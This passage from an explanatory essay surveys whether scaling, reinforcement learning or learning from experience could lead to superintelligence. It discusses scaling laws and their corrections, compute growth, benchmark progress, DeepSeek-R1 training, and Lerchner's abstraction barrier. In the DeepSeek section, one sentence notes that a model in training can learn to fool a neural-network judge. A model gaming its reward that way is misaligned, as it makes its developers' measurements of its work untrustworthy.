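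Genewein and colleagues describe another difficulty, the abstraction barrier, which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern network trained on the usual number of tokens, but with all the scientific content dating from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this network would arrive at relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would have no concept of calculus or electromagnetism to build on. This seems right, but its implications are unclear. Seventeenth-century scientists couldn't have arrived at quantum mechanics from their libraries either, and they lacked the measurements as well as the concepts. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network would fail for lack of concepts or for lack of measurements.

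### The bitter lesson

The usual argument for expecting scaling to succeed comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years, methods that made the most of growing computing power beat those that relied on human knowledge. In 1997, a machine built around massive search defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, features learned by neural networks replaced hand-designed ones.

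Sutton, who is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, says that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, which makes relying on it a tempting mistake. Later the approach reaches a plateau, while the price of computation keeps falling. He expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computation.

Genewein and colleagues agree that scale matters but add that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further multiplies the work by 35, and a computer a thousand times faster searches only about two moves further. A standard shortcut, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, can reduce the 35 to about six, so that the same thousandfold speedup adds nearly four moves. Genewein and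 colleagues attribute the breakthroughs to gains of this kind, from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of which positions are promising.

The two views are closer than they look. The Go programs that Sutton praises learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, so they used computation to make their own search more efficient. He objects to people supplying that efficiency by hand. For language models, though, people supplied much of it, including the design of the network and the training text. Sutton supports general methods that can use more computation, but his essay doesn't mention language models or show that predicting human text is the best of these methods.

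### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how fast prediction improves. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) that training sets. The loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time were not the bottleneck. Similar curves described the effects of more data and more compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40.

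These curves are predictable but very shallow. At 0.95 per doubling, halving the loss takes a network about 9,000 times as large.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens.

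Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks and concluded that earlier ones such as Gopher were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They found that size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a network with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering many school and professional subjects, which was more than seven points higher than Gopher.

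Researchers have disagreed about what went wrong in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan's group had lowered the learning rate during training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, similarly blames the group's reliance on unfinished training runs. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, have a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small network, and most of their networks were small. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to small networks and left out the same parameters, they got nearly the 2020 result. They also trained five tiny networks and found that counting all the parameters gave the 2022 answer, while counting them Kaplan's way gave the 2020 answer. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.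 This looks convincing, although the largest of the five networks had fewer than five million parameters.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula for the loss L of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

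1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and for a network with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger run uses a hundred times as much compute, 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³. This halves the part of the loss that training can remove, but the total loss falls by only 6% because most of it is the unavoidable 1.69.

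A loss of 1.94 means that the network gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities together). A loss of 1.81 means about 16%, and the best possible average is 18%. These small differences compound with each token, so over a text of a thousand tokens, the larger network gives the actual text a probability about 10⁵³ times higher.

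These numbers don't show what the larger network can do, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the last digit of a calculation. A network that guesses the digit at random has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a network that can do the arithmetic has a loss near zero. Learning arithmetic would lower the average by only 0.0023, about 2% of the difference between the two networks above. A better memory for song lyrics could lower it by the same amount.

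Tests of ability make the connection between loss and ability even harder to see. If a task takes ten steps and every step has to be right, a network that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some reported "emergent" abilities may come from this kind of scoring. A company can forecast its next model's loss quite well without knowing which tasks the model will be able to do.

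### Later corrections

The constants above are wrong, though the main conclusion holds. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of Hoffmann's figures and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had done fewer than 500. Rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the formula noticeably less accurate. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

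| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times as much of each | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Limit for a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Scaling looks somewhat less rewarding in the corrected version, where the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The corrected constants also imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended and used, whereas the published constants imply about 70.

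That ratio has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that this hardly affects the recommended ratio. Mistakes in applying the method can still waste some money. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses of networks trained on equal compute budgets. Because the true curve isn't a parabola, the shortcut introduces an error, which they estimate amounted to 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.

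The shape of the formula is a more serious problem. It adds a penalty for limited size to a penalty for limited data, as if the two were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that extra data helps a larger network more. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k, cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. When they predicted their largest runs from smaller ones, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. At the scale of today's largest models, the best ratio of text to parameters can differ a hundredfold between the two formulas. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also reports that general-purpose regression methods describe the Chinchilla data better than the formula does, although the recommended balance between size and data comes out about the same.

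Whether the fitted loss has a floor at all depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla formula implies that the loss can never fall below about 0.2, while a slightly more accurate one implies that it can fall to zero. It would be unwise to infer from such fits whether machine intelligence has a limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local summary of measurements, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

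Developers now deliberately depart from the rule of 20 because it minimizes only the compute used in training. Running the model also takes compute every time someone uses it, and a smaller network needs less. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style network and expects it to process 10¹³ tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter network on 2.84 times as much text instead saves 28% of the total compute for training and use. One version of Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters, the same as Chinchilla, but Meta reportedly trained it on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). That is over 200 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues had tested their formula only up to about 100.

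### How fast effective compute grows

If prediction improves with compute, the next question is how much compute there will be. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors to estimate the growth of effective compute (hardware and algorithms together):

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, and stress that errors in the three factors compound.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Basis | Uncertainty |
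|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.5 | Six decades of hardware trends | Probably the smallest |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 | About one decade | Depends on what investors are willing to pay |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 | About one decade, much of it from image recognition | Other estimates reach 6 |

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which roughly matches the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The product of all three, about 11, is also close to the 10.7 in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, partly because both use a factor of about 3 for algorithms. If that factor is 6 instead, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year, and after five years it is 32 times as large as it would be with a factor of 3.

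Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. A company that spends $10 billion this year and increases that 2.5-fold every year would spend $95 trillion a year after a decade, which is most of what the world produces annually. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give a 4.5-fold increase each year, and the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take about three years instead of two. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate when researchers have less new hardware for their experiments, which is doubtful.

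If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would be ten billion times larger after ten years. If the Chinchilla formula held over that range and there were enough text, the avoidable part of the loss would shrink to about 3% of Chinchilla's, and the network would predict human writing nearly as well as anything could. Whether it would also be superintelligent depends on the first claim, that prediction requires understanding. The formula can't settle this, because it predicts only the loss.

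### Measured progress

Scores on direct tests of AI ability have risen very quickly. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows comparisons between old and new models that were never given the same tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published by Epoch, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 and its o1 (December 2024) a score of 142.3. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gives it 167. The score therefore rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. The points have no absolute meaning. They show that progress has not slowed, but nobody knows which score would correspond to superintelligence, or whether an index made from existing benchmarks could measure it.

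Time horizons are easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled humans need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months, and a correction METR made to its method in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%.

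METR no longer has enough tasks that the newest models fail, so it can't reliably find the task length at which they fail half the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it can't measure reliably above 16 hours with its current tasks. The newest models may have horizons of 20 hours or 200. Even a reliable figure would describe success only half the time, which is not good enough for most work that people want to hand over.

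Models have also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections can hardly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, but they are a reason not to treat the early score as a precise measure of what models could do at the time.

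The rise in scores is good evidence that AI systems can turn more computation into more ability, but much weaker evidence that training a larger network on more text would have produced the same gains on its own. Since late 2024, the leading models have combined pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Genewein and colleagues say that these later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining in the compute they use. A fair test of scale would be to train the same kind of network by the same recipe at several sizes and compare what the networks can do. The scaling-law experiments come closest to this, but they measure loss rather than ability.

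### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues showed with Chinchilla that a larger network needs proportionately more text, but people don't write fast enough to supply it. By one of their estimates, a network with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Repeated training on the same text has limited benefit, and the Chinchilla formula assumes that nearly all the text is new.

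Models can also write more training data. Simply training each model on the previous one's output doesn't seem to work, as experiments have found that quality stagnates and then degenerates. It helps to spend extra computation on improving the output first. A model can try a problem many times, check the results and keep the best ones as training data for its successor. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, improved without any human games by searching ahead for better moves and then training its network to choose those moves immediately. Simulations and records of AI systems at work can also provide more data as compute increases.

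All of these depend on a way to tell good output from bad. The rules determine who won in AlphaZero's games, and a proof checker or a set of software tests can judge proofs or code, but nothing comparable exists for a political essay or a theory in history. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a reply to Genewein and colleagues, argue that the shortage is of outside confirmation that text is true, rather than of text itself, which models can produce endlessly. They work at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and think the best source of confirmation is commerce, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. They predict that data from such markets will be better than simulated data, and they name results that would refute them.

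Their diagnosis is more persuasive than their remedy. A delivered parcel confirms that an order went through, but it is hard to see how millions of such confirmations would teach a model physics. If they are right about the diagnosis, progress should be rapid in mathematics and programming and slower wherever checking an answer is as hard as finding it. The sharp rise in FrontierMath scores fits the prediction of rapid progress in mathematics, but it doesn't test whether progress is slower where answers are hard to check.

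### Cost and power

Each improvement along the loss curves is more expensive than the last. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. More compute means more spending on chips, data centers and electricity. Larger systems are also harder to engineer, because their chips are idle for longer while they wait for data from memory or from one another.

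Genewein and colleagues reply that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a given AI workload by a factor of at least four every year. If that continues, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The prices companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate.

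But these figures describe the price of what AI can already do. The first model to reach a new level is still expensive, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems may need much more compute. Falling prices help this route indirectly if revenue from cheap models covers the cost of the next expensive one. That could continue for a long time or stop within a few years, depending on how much customers will pay for the next improvement, which a scaling law can't predict.

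### Whether scale is enough

Some of the people who made scaling famous now think the period of progress through scaling is over. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that showed the value of large networks in 2012. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he divides recent AI history into an age of research, which lasted until 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks models are already so large that making them larger won't transform them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and says that scaling language models will never produce human-level AI.

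Transformer, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and describes the doubt as mostly a hunch. Progress since Sutskever's remark does not settle the question. The Epoch index kept climbing at about the same rate, which is evidence against a plateau, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which were products of research. This fits fairly well with the prediction that progress would need both new ideas and big computers.

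Most researchers seem to share some of his doubt. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates GPT-5, and people in the field have often misjudged what the next model would do. It is also unclear what the respondents counted as a current approach. Someone who had only pretraining in mind could answer "very unlikely" and still expect companies to reach AGI by adding other methods to it.

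Genewein and colleagues also say that pretraining alone, at any scale, is insufficient for AGI, let alone ASI. They expect developers to keep adding components such as memory and continual learning. They disagree with the more pessimistic critics about whether these additions will be enough or the whole method must be abandoned.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that even if individual models stopped improving at human level, more compute would still allow millions or billions of copies to run at many times human speed. They find it hard to deny that the result would be ASI. This raises the problem with collectives again, because it is unclear whether a billion similar minds could divide up a problem without mostly repeating one another's work. The argument also depends on someone building the first human-level system. If both obstacles can be overcome, the remaining uncertainty is how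 long the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing.

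## Learning by trial and error instead of from human text

Some researchers see reinforcement learning (RL) as a route to superintelligence because a program that learns from the results of its own actions doesn't depend on the supply of human writing and isn't limited to what people already know. The classic example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to copy.

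### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result that runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first all these numbers are useless. But the program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first looks ahead several hundred times. Each look follows one line of play to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position and adds it to the record of the move that started the line. To decide which move to look at next, the search gives each one a score:

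Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result from the earlier times the search looked at the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has looked at it, N is the total of n over all moves, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%. The program has taken 16 looks, 12 at A with an average of −0.2 and 4 at B with an average of +0.4. With c = 1, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × 4/13 ≈ 0.02 and B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.64, so the next look goes to B. If B ends up with 80 of the first 100 looks, the program will probably play B. Training then shifts the network's probabilities from 70 and 30 towards 20 and 80. After the game, training also shifts the estimates for all the positions towards the actual result.

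The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, which become better training targets. This loop doesn't use human play, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program in each.

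The loop relies on three properties of board games. The rules are exact, so the search can compute which position follows each move. Every game ends with a clear result, and computers can play many games quickly. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts superhuman chess at about 20 million training games in four hours, and beating Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, at 44 million in nine hours. That is roughly 1,400 games a second. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. If each trial took a day, as many biology experiments do, 44 million trials in a row would take 120,000 years.

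AlphaZero was also less general than its name suggests. The same design learned all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Only the learning method carried over, and each new game needed its own simulator and training run.

### From board games to reasoning models

Language has none of these properties. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step, and no rule determines whether an essay is good. Developers therefore trained models on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, but the company published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, explained how to do it.

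Guo and colleagues started with a base model (a language model that has only been pretrained) and gave it no worked solutions to copy. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A simple program compared the answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward. The researchers avoided using another neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to fool it.

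The training method compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

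On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, this training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its earlier steps without having been shown how. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so for the released version, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further stages of training.

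Guo and colleagues called the first version R1-Zero, but unlike AlphaZero, it started from a network pretrained on human text. AlphaZero could learn from random play because even random games eventually end, and one player sometimes wins. A network that produces random tokens will practically never solve a competition problem, and if all eight attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the weights don't change. R1-Zero could learn only because pretraining had already made it right some of the time.

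### New abilities or better odds

RL may only make a language model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally, without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

A made-up example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after RL it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

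Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models were better on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30%. But once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results.

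Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems the small model could solve. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after RL, and the same model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's solutions instead.

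Several later papers disagree. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They report that it beat its starting model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, if the training follows a curriculum, which typically starts with easier problems and adds harder ones as the model improves. This addresses the case in which all eight attempts fail, since a model that can't solve a problem at the start of training may be able to solve it later.

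Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result, so the papers don't flatly contradict each other. Together they suggest that short training on a narrow set of problems mostly raises the odds of a correct answer, and that longer and more varied training can sometimes do more.

The distinction between improving an old ability and creating a new one also matters less than it seems to. Small gains in reliability on each step multiply over a long proof, so a model that almost never finished one may come to finish it regularly. Even if RL has only made an existing ability more reliable, the model can now do proofs that in practice it couldn't do before. Yue and colleagues make a related point, that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would eventually solve everything.

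### What more compute buys

RL needs its own scaling laws because the ones for pretraining describe how well a model predicts text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure how success rates rise during training. The rates followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Many details of the method changed only how quickly a model reached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. The curve shows that more training on one set of problems eventually brings little improvement. It doesn't show that RL as a whole is nearing its limit, because one would expect an S-curve from any score that can't go above 100%.

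The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of essays in 2025 that RL improves models much less per unit of compute than pretraining did. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. In pretraining, it learns from every token. At the Chinchilla loss of 1.94, which is about 2.8 bits per token, 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits. Ord also used OpenAI's published charts for o1 to estimate that about 10,000 times as much RL is needed to match the improvement from 100 times as much thinking time.

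He added that the early gains took little extra compute only because RL was a small part of the total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, doing ten times as much RL raises the total by 9%. If the two use the same amount, ten times as much RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. This matters more now that the later stages of training, much of which is RL, rival pretraining in compute.

One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the 28,000 bits concern wording, names and other details that have nothing to do with reasoning, while the single bit shows whether the reasoning worked. Developers can also choose problems of the right difficulty. Checking an answer gives a full bit if the model is right half the time, but only 0.08 bits on average if it is right 1% of the time. And a company has to pay for the expensive exploration only once, because it can then train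 other models on the solutions. These replies make Ord's comparison of bits look too pessimistic, but they don't answer his point about cost, which is simple arithmetic.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue that AI will have to go much further than learning from checkable exam questions. They think human data is nearly used up in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, act through more than text, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. They also want rewards to come from the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, could learn from the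 person's heart rate and sleep over many months.

Sutton made a more basic objection to language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said they learn to imitate what people would say rather than to predict what will happen. He regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is right or wrong, so experience can't show a model what to correct.

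This describes pretraining well, but not how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. That model had a goal in Sutton's sense, which was to give a correct answer, and training changed its weights according to whether it did. His objection still partly applies, because most of the goals in such training are short tasks with an automatic checker, and the learning stops when the developer releases the model.

Researchers who favor learning from experience also point to how people and animals learn. Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning in the 1980s. According to Transformer, it was years before anyone realized that the brain's dopamine system runs on the same algorithm. A learner playing a game compares successive estimates of its chance of winning instead of waiting for the game to end. If its estimate rises from 50% to 80% after a move, it raises the earlier estimate part of the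 way towards 80%.

But machines need an enormous amount of experience to learn this way. Transformer's reporter needed about 50 supervised hours to learn to drive, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo aims to drive better than a teenager. Even so, an agent that needed anything like this much practice could never learn a job in which each attempt takes a month.

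Several researchers have left large AI companies to pursue alternatives such as this one. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is built around reinforcement learning (RL). The departures show that experienced people take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works. Transformer describes some of the alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical. The best-documented gains from RL since AlphaZero have come from adding it to language models, which are already trained on human text, rather than from starting again without that text.

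### Frozen weights

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user corrects the model, the correction affects the rest of that conversation, but the network that answers the next user is the same.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, is hard to add because new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a network with one weight, y = wx, is trained on three points that follow y = 2x, so its weight is 2. If it then trains only on points that follow y = 3x, the weight moves to 3, and the error on the old points rises from 0 to 14. One remedy is to penalize changes to weights that mattered before. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of the new points, the weight settles at 2.5, and the error is 3.5 on both sets. A single weight can't fit both sets, but a network with billions of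 weights has room for old and new knowledge if training can find changes that don't interfere. Another remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which works but takes more computation per update.

Many current systems avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. They save notes, documents or successful solutions and put them back into the model's input when they seem relevant. Genewein and colleagues say that some people call this continual learning in the widest sense and compare it with how human culture accumulates in books. This works well for facts, but it is less clear that it works for skills, since reading notes about a skill often can't replace practice. Developers can also train the next model on what the current one produced, so the series of models learns even though no single model does.

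Frozen weights are a limitation, but probably a weaker objection than Sutton's remarks imply. Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights frozen. They test a model before releasing it, and those tests would mean less if the model changed every day. Users could also teach it falsehoods.

### The abstraction barrier

The case for learning from experience rests partly on the idea that human text can only take a system as far as human concepts. The most explicit version is Alexander Lerchner's abstraction barrier, which includes a thought experiment about a network trained only on science from before Newton. It grew out of his work on consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation isn't intrinsic to physics, because someone with experiences first has to divide continuous physical processes into meaningful symbols. Applied to science, this suggests that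 a computer can rearrange concepts people have already extracted from the world, but can't find a new one such as force.

The argument is weakest where it moves from consciousness to science. Even if only a conscious being can give symbols their meaning, a system without experiences might still find a new way of dividing up its data that improves its predictions, and scientists could use it. Lerchner's argument would then be true but wouldn't limit what AI can discover. Genewein and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, which seems more convincing. New concepts have to be tested against reality, so however quickly an AI may invent physical laws, it can confirm them only as fast as experiments can be run.

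Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. He thinks AI has mastered induction, which finds patterns in data, and is rapidly mastering deduction, which draws conclusions from axioms, but lacks abduction, the leap to a new explanation. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein found when very little data required a new theory. If he is right, the argument that a good enough compressor will find the laws behind its data has a gap, because there was hardly any such data to compress.

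*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026. Developers would give an AI everything known before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915. Telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably work, so developers would have to train a new one only on text from before 1911.

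People have begun to build such models. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. That matches the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter recommended after the Chinchilla experiments, but the training used only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute in the largest training run with a published estimate. A cutoff of 1930 is also too late for this purpose, because relativity was well known by then.

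Another problem is that information from after the cutoff date can leak into the training data. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages, since these can insert present-day facts into old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that the training data included later text.

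If a model like this failed to find relativity, the reason would be unclear, because the model would be far weaker than current ones even at ordinary tasks. Success would be much more informative, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training data. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a cleaner method, in which researchers invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and test whether an AI can discover them. They can use the strongest models available, because no text about those worlds exists. If AI did well there but still found nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining laws of nature might be too complex or too hard to test.

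### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is a partial test of the abstraction barrier, because new results don't require experiments. AI companies have also overstated what their models have achieved in it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list didn't know about.

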